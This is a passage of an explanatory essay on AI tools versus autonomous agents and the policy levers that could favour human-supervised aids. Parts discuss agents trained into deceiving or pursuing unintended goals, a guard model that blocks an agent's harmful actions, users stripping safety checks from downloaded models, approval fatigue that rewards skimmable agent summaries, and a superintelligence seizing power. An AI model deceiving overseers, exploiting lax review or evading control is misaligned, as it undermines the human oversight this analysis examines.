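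Whether they are right to stop depends on how much a mistake costs. An unsupervised agent could finish 21 tasks in the 420 minutes that one supervised task takes. Suppose about two of those fail, each success is worth $100, and approval would have caught every failure. The unsupervised agent then produces about $1,900 of good work, and the supervised one produces $100. Checking is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about $900, even before counting the checker's pay. Few mistakes on a page of product descriptions would cost that much, but a wrong dose of medicine easily could.

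The pressure that Gwern described is therefore real, but its strength depends on the work. It is strongest where work is fast, mistakes do little harm and there is plenty more to do. It is much weaker where something other than human review causes most of the delay. If a laboratory needs six weeks to grow its cells, an hour for a scientist to read the plan adds little to the total time.

People also have quicker ways to check than approving every step. Someone who looked at one step in twenty would spend only 20 minutes, but if mistakes were spread evenly she would catch about one in twenty of them. She could also set a spending limit in advance or look at the finished result. Each of these saves time by giving the machine more freedom between checks, so in practice people are usually deciding how much autonomy to allow rather than whether to allow any.

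Many companies have so far given agents little autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of people who build and run agents, in which 68 per cent deployed them restrictively, typically with no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping the 200-step task every ten steps would require 20 checks, which would take 40 minutes at two minutes each. However, a reviewer probably could not check ten steps properly in the time she used to spend on one.

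### Drexler's services

Two proposals are meant to get most of the benefit of powerful AI without a general agent. The engineer Eric Drexler made one of them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each deliver a particular result within set limits on time and resources. He thought it was misleading to imagine one machine that can do everything.

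A translation service, for example, would receive a book, translate it using the computing it has been allotted, and stop. It could translate better than any person without making long-term plans, because translation doesn't require them. Other services could design a circuit, look for faults in the design or estimate its cost. Some would help engineers develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything, although no single service would be a general agent.

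Drexler's design also puts people between the services. One service could propose five designs for a bridge, another could criticise them, and the city's engineers could choose. Aguirre uses the same idea in his plan for tools. He accepts that such a system might take more engineering effort than one enormous model, and he relies on computing limits to make it the practical choice.

A user could turn these services into an agent with only a few changes to the wrapper that sold the coats. The wrapper would ask a planning service for a list of jobs, send each job to the right service, pass the results along and ask for a new list. If a service required someone's approval before it continued, the wrapper could supply that too, unless the service could reliably tell a person from a program. Nothing would limit what the combined system did, even if every service stayed within its own limits.

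This need not be a disaster, because people can read the wrapper's written goal, the messages between the services leave a record, and anybody with access can stop the program. An agent trained as a single system to finish long tasks gives people less to inspect. But these advantages last only while someone reads the record. They also don't protect workers from being replaced, since linked services could do that just as the four programs in the insurance office did.

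Since 2019 developers have found it more convenient to train one general model for thousands of jobs than to build thousands of specialised systems. They often use the model much as Drexler described, giving it one request, a fixed budget and no memory of the last customer. But these limits depend on how a company runs the model, and the company can relax them quickly.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

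The other proposal is *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and fellow researchers proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate what people write and then to give answers people like. Bengio's group thinks both kinds of training can teach a system to pursue goals or to deceive, so they would instead train Scientist AI to find good explanations for what it observes.

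Scientist AI would have two main parts, one to produce theories that could explain the data and one to use those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, which take into account that several theories may fit the data. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, it might answer that the chance is 70 per cent. It would have no incentive to persuade the doctor to prescribe the drug, and it would not try to make its prediction come true.

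The group wants to use Scientist AI for research and as a guard on agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and would block the action if that probability was too high. This could be far quicker than asking a person, but the limit would have to be very strict. If the guard allowed any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, a task of 200 such actions could carry a combined risk of about 2 per cent.

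In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a finished system. It is not yet clear whether anyone can build a system that models the world as accurately as the leading agents do. A less accurate one may not recognise a harmful plan by the agent it is monitoring.

Again, a short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The shop's employee could have an ordinary language model suggest ten ways to sell more coats, use Scientist AI to estimate the probability that each would work, and let the program carry out the most promising. If the program repeated this every hour, the result would be an agent, and possibly a very good one, because its predictions would be honest and accurate. It might be safer than most agents now in use if the program also checked each plan's probability of harm and rejected the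 dangerous ones, but the employee could leave that check out.

Both designs offer protection against a machine that develops goals nobody gave it, which is a serious danger, but not against people who want an agent and are willing to write a few lines of code. A company that ran such a system on its own computers could watch for wrappers and refuse to serve them, though it would lose paying customers. If it published the model for anyone to download, it couldn't block wrappers this way, and users could probably remove any safety measures built into the model.

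Supporters of tools therefore need more than good design. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode on a later series of essays by Aguirre, lists liability, limits on access and external guardrails alongside tools built for particular purposes. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies new technologies, has used interviews with Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and others to describe a scenario in which societies pursue tools rather than AGI. The scenario is not a forecast, so it can help people judge whether they would want such a future, but not whether competition would allow it.

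### What people are connecting agents to

If tools tend to become agents, we should see some sign of it in what people use. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 small programs that give AI systems access to something outside themselves. Programmers also call these programs "tools", in a different sense from "tool AI". All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to other software.

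The study sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools let it read something, such as a database. Reasoning tools help it analyse. Action tools let it change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools accounted for 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 per cent in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

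Users also moved towards more general tools. A program that controls a web browser can do nearly anything a person can do online, unlike one that can only send cryptocurrency. General tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of software that let the agent act.

Some of the details are more reassuring. Tools for software work accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads, and most action tools belonged to occupations in which mistakes have moderate consequences. Even in riskier occupations, the tools usually covered the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools could process images, for instance, but not authorise prescriptions. Finance was an exception, as the number of tool collections that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

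The figures count installations, not actions. Somebody who installs a tool may try it once or use it a thousand times a day. Download records existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 collections, and the study had to assume that each installation used every tool in a collection equally. Stein thinks the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The data also begin in the month the standard appeared, so part of the rise may simply reflect the early growth of a new technology.

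More importantly, the numbers are a poor measure of autonomy. As Stein points out, autonomy depends on how the agent is set up, not on which tools it has. Two offices could install the same program for sending emails. In one, the agent drafts each message and a clerk presses "send". In the other, it sends 500 a day and nobody in the office reads them. Each office would appear in the study as one download of an action tool.

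Anthropic's Economic Index sorts uses of Claude into automation and augmentation. In a sample of Claude app conversations from November 2025, 52 per cent were augmentation and 45 per cent automation. Three months earlier, automation had led by 49 per cent to 47. App users were therefore not moving steadily towards handing over their work.

In the index's September 2025 report, automation made up 77 per cent of use by companies that build Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use in the app. This fits Gwern's argument, since a company that sends thousands of requests has the most to gain by taking people out of the process. The difference also partly reflects the set-up, because a program that sends a request cannot discuss the answer.

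These labels describe single exchanges. A novelist who tells Claude to fix the punctuation in a chapter is automating a task, but she still directs the book. Anthropic's definition counts a manager's hour-long discussion of a dismissal with Claude as augmentation, even if he then does exactly what Claude recommends. And when a company's software sends a request, the index cannot show whether an employee checks the result before anybody acts on it. Neither set of figures shows who is responsible when something goes wrong, or whether people would have accepted a more limited system if offered one.

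### What happens to the person who approves

All of these arrangements rely on a person who pays attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at the job. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automatic system does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared in the rare emergency when she has to step in.

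The user of an AI agent wants a task done, but she is also supposed to stop the agent if it is about to do harm. To do that well, she would have to follow its plan, its reasoning and every program it calls on, which come faster than she can read. After enough requests for permission, she stops looking closely, which people in the field call *approval fatigue*. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who take an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

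The damage could then spread to later versions of the agent. Developers often train systems on signs that users are satisfied, such as approvals. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without reading it, training may reward the agent for writing more summaries like that. The next user has even less reason to look closely, and her approvals go into the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it if a company treats a click on "approve" as evidence that the action was right.

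Mitchell and colleagues offer this loop as a possibility but did not test it experimentally. Much of their other evidence comes from users' own accounts or from studies of other tasks. One such study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that programmers can no longer review code. The evidence from medicine that doctors lose skill is also thin. But their central claim does not need all of this to be true. A person with 200 requests to handle and two minutes for each would probably give the last one less thought than the first.

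One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one step of a long plan that is already under way. Another reply is that oversight will matter less as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that training on users' preferences can achieve this, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less careful.

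They still support human oversight. They want developers to have the user write down her own view before she sees the agent's, and to group related actions so she can judge them together. Employers could give reviewers breaks, have them do some of the work without AI, and make sure whoever approves an action does not profit from it. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten in the morning and four out of ten in the afternoon, she needs a rest or a shorter shift.

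Most of these measures take time and require companies to make their products less convenient, even though convenience is why they sell. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully workers review is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against them. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine.

Asking people for fewer decisions and giving them longer for each would help. Ding and colleagues suggest that people could delegate routine, low-risk tasks almost completely if the results can be undone, and stay involved where the stakes are high. If 190 of the 200 steps were routine, a person could spend ten minutes instead of two on each of the other ten, and finish in 100 minutes instead of 400.

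Someone still has to identify those ten steps. Deleting an old folder looks routine, but it could have destroyed the online shop's only copy of last year's orders. If the agent decides which steps need her attention, she is relying on the same judgement she is supposed to be checking. If she decides in advance, she will sometimes be wrong, and a rule strict enough to catch every such folder would soon require her to approve 200 steps again.

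## How governments, companies and the public could favour aids

The online shop will soon stop paying someone to approve 200 steps if its rival approves none. Governments could change that by making aids cheaper, making highly autonomous systems expensive or illegal, or reserving certain decisions for people. Companies could adopt some of these policies voluntarily, but a company that did so alone would still face competition from rivals that did not.

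### What public money could buy

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine ways to encourage pro-worker AI. They would start with health care and schools because the government is already the biggest customer in both. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. The government could, for instance, pay for care that nurse practitioners give using AI tools. Public money has changed hospitals before. After a 2009 law introduced subsidies and penalties, the share of American hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade.

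That law got software into hospitals, but getting the right kind is harder. If the government paid a fixed fee for each diagnosis, a hospital could profit from replacing its doctors as easily as from helping them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore want a central team of AI experts to advise government agencies. The team would have to compete with industry for staff, since companies hired close to 70 per cent of American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

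Federal grants could also support research on how to design AI that works well with people, which the experiments with doctors suggest is difficult. The government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference, although most leading research now happens in companies. They would award some of the money through prize competitions, so that officials don't have to choose a design in advance. Most entrants would fail, as most subsidised firms do in China, and the economists are not sure this would be politically acceptable in the United States.

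### Who has the bargaining power

Other proposals would give workers and small companies more influence over AI. Stricter merger rules could help start-ups survive without selling to a dominant AI company that profits from automation. But the start-ups would serve the same customers, and if those customers want to cut their wage bills, more competition might only make automation cheaper.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want unions and other groups to have a say in how employers use AI. Unions would sometimes use this influence to protect their existing members from newcomers. Senior aircraft mechanics, for example, might oppose a tool that let their juniors trace difficult faults, even if passengers and most mechanics gained.

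The law could give workers more control over their knowledge. A paper mill could train a system on ten years of its engineer's repairs, and current law would give her little protection. If she had a legal right over the record of those repairs, she could refuse to let the mill use it or charge for its use. But the mill could require new engineers to sign away that right as a condition of the job.

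Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest loosening licensing rules, so that a nurse practitioner with a good tool could do work that the law now reserves for doctors. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades. But licensing is also one of the few legal requirements that a person be involved in a diagnosis. Legislators would have to let nurse practitioners do the work without also letting software do it alone.

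### Taxes on people and on machines

The ninth proposal, to tax labour and machines more equally, has the most detailed research behind it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that American taxes take between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of income from labour. It puts the tax on returns from software and equipment at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. About half the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

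A simplified example shows how this favours automation. Suppose a clerk will do a job for $70 after tax, and the owner of a machine will do it for $90 after tax. If taxes take 30 per cent of what an employer pays for the clerk and 5 per cent of what he pays for the machine, the clerk costs him $100 and the machine about $95. He chooses the machine, even though the clerk would accept $20 less after tax. If taxes took 20 per cent of both payments, the clerk would cost him $87.50 and the machine $112.50, and he would hire the clerk.

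Taxes matter most when a task costs about the same whether a machine or a worker does it. A machine that does the task for a tenth of the cost will replace the worker under almost any tax system. But the last tasks a firm automates save it little. Leaving them to people would therefore cost the economy little, while automating them still puts people out of work.

In the three economists' model, the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent. The overall benefit to people would be much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38 per cent rise in what they consume.

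If Congress left the other tax rates unchanged, the economists would add an automation tax of about 10 per cent, so replacing a worker would save money only if it cut the cost of the task by more than that. The tax would raise employment by a little over 1 per cent. But it would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage, so a tax inspector would have to distinguish a tool that helps an electrician from a robot that takes over her work. Equalising the ordinary tax rates would avoid this problem.

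Congress has since moved in the other direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that a law of July 2025 cut the tax on corporations' new equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 per cent, and on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because the methods differ. The paper also estimates that employers' spending on firm-specific training faces the same 1.8 per cent rate as software. The bias against workers therefore comes mainly from taxes on their wages, not from the tax treatment of training.

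The Research Service expects the cheaper capital to raise business investment by only about 1.4 per cent, which suggests that reversing the law would not prevent much automation either. An office that rents an AI system by the month can deduct the fee immediately, as it deducts wages, whatever Congress decides about deductions for machines.

Critics think higher taxes on machines would hurt workers. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, argued that the advice in a similar MIT report would lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that supermarket staff can do other productive work when self-checkout machines free them from the tills. Some evidence supports the critics. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo themselves cite a study of faster tax deductions for equipment, which found that employment was 2 per cent higher in the American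 counties most exposed to the policy, but that wages did not change.

They conclude that cutting taxes on labour would have created many more jobs than the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and 2018. This makes a labour tax cut the safer version of the proposal, because it need not make any machine more expensive. The government would still have to make up the lost revenue elsewhere.

### When redistribution works better

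A cut in wage taxes helps only people who earn wages. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when governments should influence which technologies people invent, and when they should redistribute income instead. In their framework, an innovation's value to workers depends on how well it complements labour, how large a part labour plays in making the goods, and how well off the affected workers are. Steering innovation is worth more when the safety net is inefficient, because the government has no good way to compensate people who lose out.

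Korinek and Stiglitz find that, as technology makes labour less valuable, steering it becomes more useful up to a threshold, then less useful. Suppose a better tool raises a worker's pay by 10 per cent. She gains $2.50 an hour if she earns $25, but only 20 cents if AI has pushed her pay down to $2. She needs help more at the lower wage, but a cash payment would do her more good. They conclude that past this threshold governments should rely more on redistribution and steer technology towards people's well-being instead of their productivity.

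Nobody knows how close the threshold is, so it would be safer to set up the payments while workers still have the bargaining power to insist on them.

### Limits on the most powerful systems

Neither taxes nor subsidies would stop a company from building a system that could take over most human work. Aguirre would prevent this partly by limiting computing, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A system could use no more than 10^27 FLOP for its training and operation, and could run no faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any system that exceeded a hundredth of either limit.

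People can copy software at almost no cost, but advanced chips are hard to make. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Chip makers could build in a lock, like the one that disables a stolen phone, so that a large group of chips would stop working without a current licence.

The limit would become harder to enforce over time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable models, after five years a developer could match a system at the limit with about a hundredth of the computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance. A limit on size also does not distinguish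 between aids and replacements, and the insurance company's four programs would probably fall far below it.

Aguirre would use liability to discourage systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Normally, someone who sues over an accident has to show who was at fault. Aguirre would apply *strict liability*, the rule for explosives and wild animals, under which the responsible party pays even if it was careful. He would also make everyone involved in producing the system responsible, so that the victim would not have to work out which company caused the harm, and would hold executives personally liable in some cases. He would exempt more limited systems, which would give developers a reason to build those instead.

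Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage in one job out of 1,000 when it works alone, and in one out of 10,000 when a person approves its main steps. If the developer pays for all the damage, it would pay an average of $1,000 per unsupervised job and $100 per supervised one. The $900 difference would pay for a good deal of supervision.

Liability does much less about harms that courts do not treat as injuries. The 38 clerks, for example, could not normally sue the developer over losing their jobs to its software. Liability also fails when the damage is more than a company could ever pay. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent large-scale disasters, and he wants regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone builds them.

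### What the public wants

In March 2026 a coalition of unions, religious groups, campaigners and AI researchers issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes a "race to replace" people and calls for controllable tools instead. The coalition wrote its 33 principles over several workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Signatories now include 908 individuals and 313 organisations. Among the individuals are Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman, the economists Acemoglu and Autor, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

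One clause would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The clause does not specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the ban. Suleyman's signature is surprising, because his team at Microsoft is working towards what he calls humanist superintelligence. Signatories may therefore disagree about what the clause forbids.

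Under another clause, developers should design AI that will "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users. This goes further than keeping a person in charge, since a doctor can make every decision and still lose her skill. The declaration does not require developers to test whether users lose skills.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement. It wants workers to help decide when and how employers use AI, and it rejects the idea that adoption is inevitable. Its proposals include stronger collective bargaining, a role for workers in AI research, and government purchasing that sets an example. Unions could use such powers to obtain better aids or to block useful ones.

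The declaration's organisers point to a poll as evidence of public support. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters chose a vision in which AI serves people without replacing them and people stay in charge, while 10 per cent chose one in which AI develops quickly with few rules and markets decide what works. The margin of error was 4.7 points. The first vision also included strong privacy rights, protection for children and relationships, limits on concentrated power, and companies that answer for the harm they cause.

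A parent who cared only about protecting children would choose the first vision, even if she was happy for AI to replace accountants, so the poll does not measure support for aids alone. The second vision also left out cheaper services and faster cures, the main reasons people give for wanting replacements. The separate questions are more informative. For instance, 77 per cent wanted AI to stay under human control, while 11 per cent preferred to give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. This is evidence that voters support human oversight, but they did not have to say what they would give up for it.

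People give more varied answers about particular tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each about nine of 45 possible uses. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health care or professional work. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less where they thought it would take away something fulfilling. When answering in their own words, many favoured letting AI do much of a task while they stayed involved or had the final say.

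This is better evidence of demand for aids than the poll, though the sample is small and people may behave differently when they have to pay. It also records only the views of people handing over tasks. A traveller who wants an AI agent to book her flights keeps the final say over her holiday, but her travel agent loses a customer. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations. The workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

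### What the law already protects

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. The act's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). From July 2027, employers in the state may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system's output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that if an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using the information behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records.

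In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software examines timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. If a reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the software's result to dismiss her. The reviewer has to do more than click "approve", although a manager who wants to agree with the software may well find something in the file to support it.

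Newsom also signed a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers may not hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. From January 2027, employers must disclose when automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, and which jobs and tasks it affects.

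These laws protect human roles in particular decisions, but they do not favour aids as such. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* notes that the package is mostly not about companies using AI to replace workers. The insurance company could still replace its 38 clerks with software, as long as a person decided to dismiss them. It probably wouldn't have to disclose the reason, because 38 dismissals are too few to count as a mass layoff, which means at least 50 people within 30 days. No American law yet seems to reward a company for choosing an aid over a replacement, and the 2025 tax cut on software applies to both.

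### Whether officials can tell aids from replacements

Even economists who want to steer technology can disagree about the same kind of device. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, which presents Korinek and Stiglitz's ideas, praises augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use a very similar device, a hard hat, as an example of a tool that makes a mechanic's training less valuable.

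Newsom faced a similar problem in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act. He complained that it would impose duties on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The version he later signed applies to discipline and dismissal but no longer to hiring or promotion.

Many of the proposed measures, however, such as a lower tax on wages, do not require anyone to classify a machine as an aid or a replacement. California's law covers systems that "assist or replace" human judgement, so a court need only decide whether a person properly confirmed the dismissal. Officials do have to make the distinction when they give grants or buy software. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that this is hard in general but think it is feasible in particular sectors. A school authority could, for example,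 try a teaching tool for a year and stop paying for it if schools used it to cut staff.

### Whether rivals would build replacements anyway

Rules that apply to a whole market protect the firms that follow them. Every hospital in California must keep a professional's judgement, so none can undercut the others by dropping it. Such rules offer less protection when the work can be done elsewhere. A patient needs her nurse in the room, but an insurer could send its claims to an office in another state or country.

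Foreign competition makes it more expensive for a country to protect ordinary jobs, but not impossible. If foreign software handles insurance claims more cheaply, people in a country that keeps its claims clerks will pay more for insurance. They can decide that the jobs are worth the higher price, as many countries do when they support their farmers.

Competition over superintelligence is more dangerous, because a country that holds back could fear losing a war. Aguirre thinks that at least China and the United States would each have to decide against building it and agree on a way to verify that the other had stopped. They might do so out of self-interest, since he expects a superintelligence to take power from whoever builds it. He points out that armies have chosen not to create cloned soldiers, although they probably could. But clones would take about twenty years to grow up, whereas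 each more capable AI system can earn money and help an army almost immediately. Aguirre also admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing technology they strongly want have not had a great record.

### What delay would cost

Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks narrow tools could provide most of the benefits in the meantime. AlphaFold, for instance, took about a 100,000th of the computing that went into GPT-4, so his limit would not affect it. If AGI offered something that tools could not, people could build it later, once they knew how to do so safely. He expects that almost everyone would still benefit, though people who died while waiting would not.

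Suppose a five-year delay in one treatment leads to 500,000 deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion of them by more than 1 in 16,000. If it held up a hundred such treatments, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 160. Someone who thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction might accept either delay. But this argument applies only to systems that might cause such a disaster, so it is no reason to hold back a narrow program that diagnoses patients who have no doctor, even though that program is a replacement.
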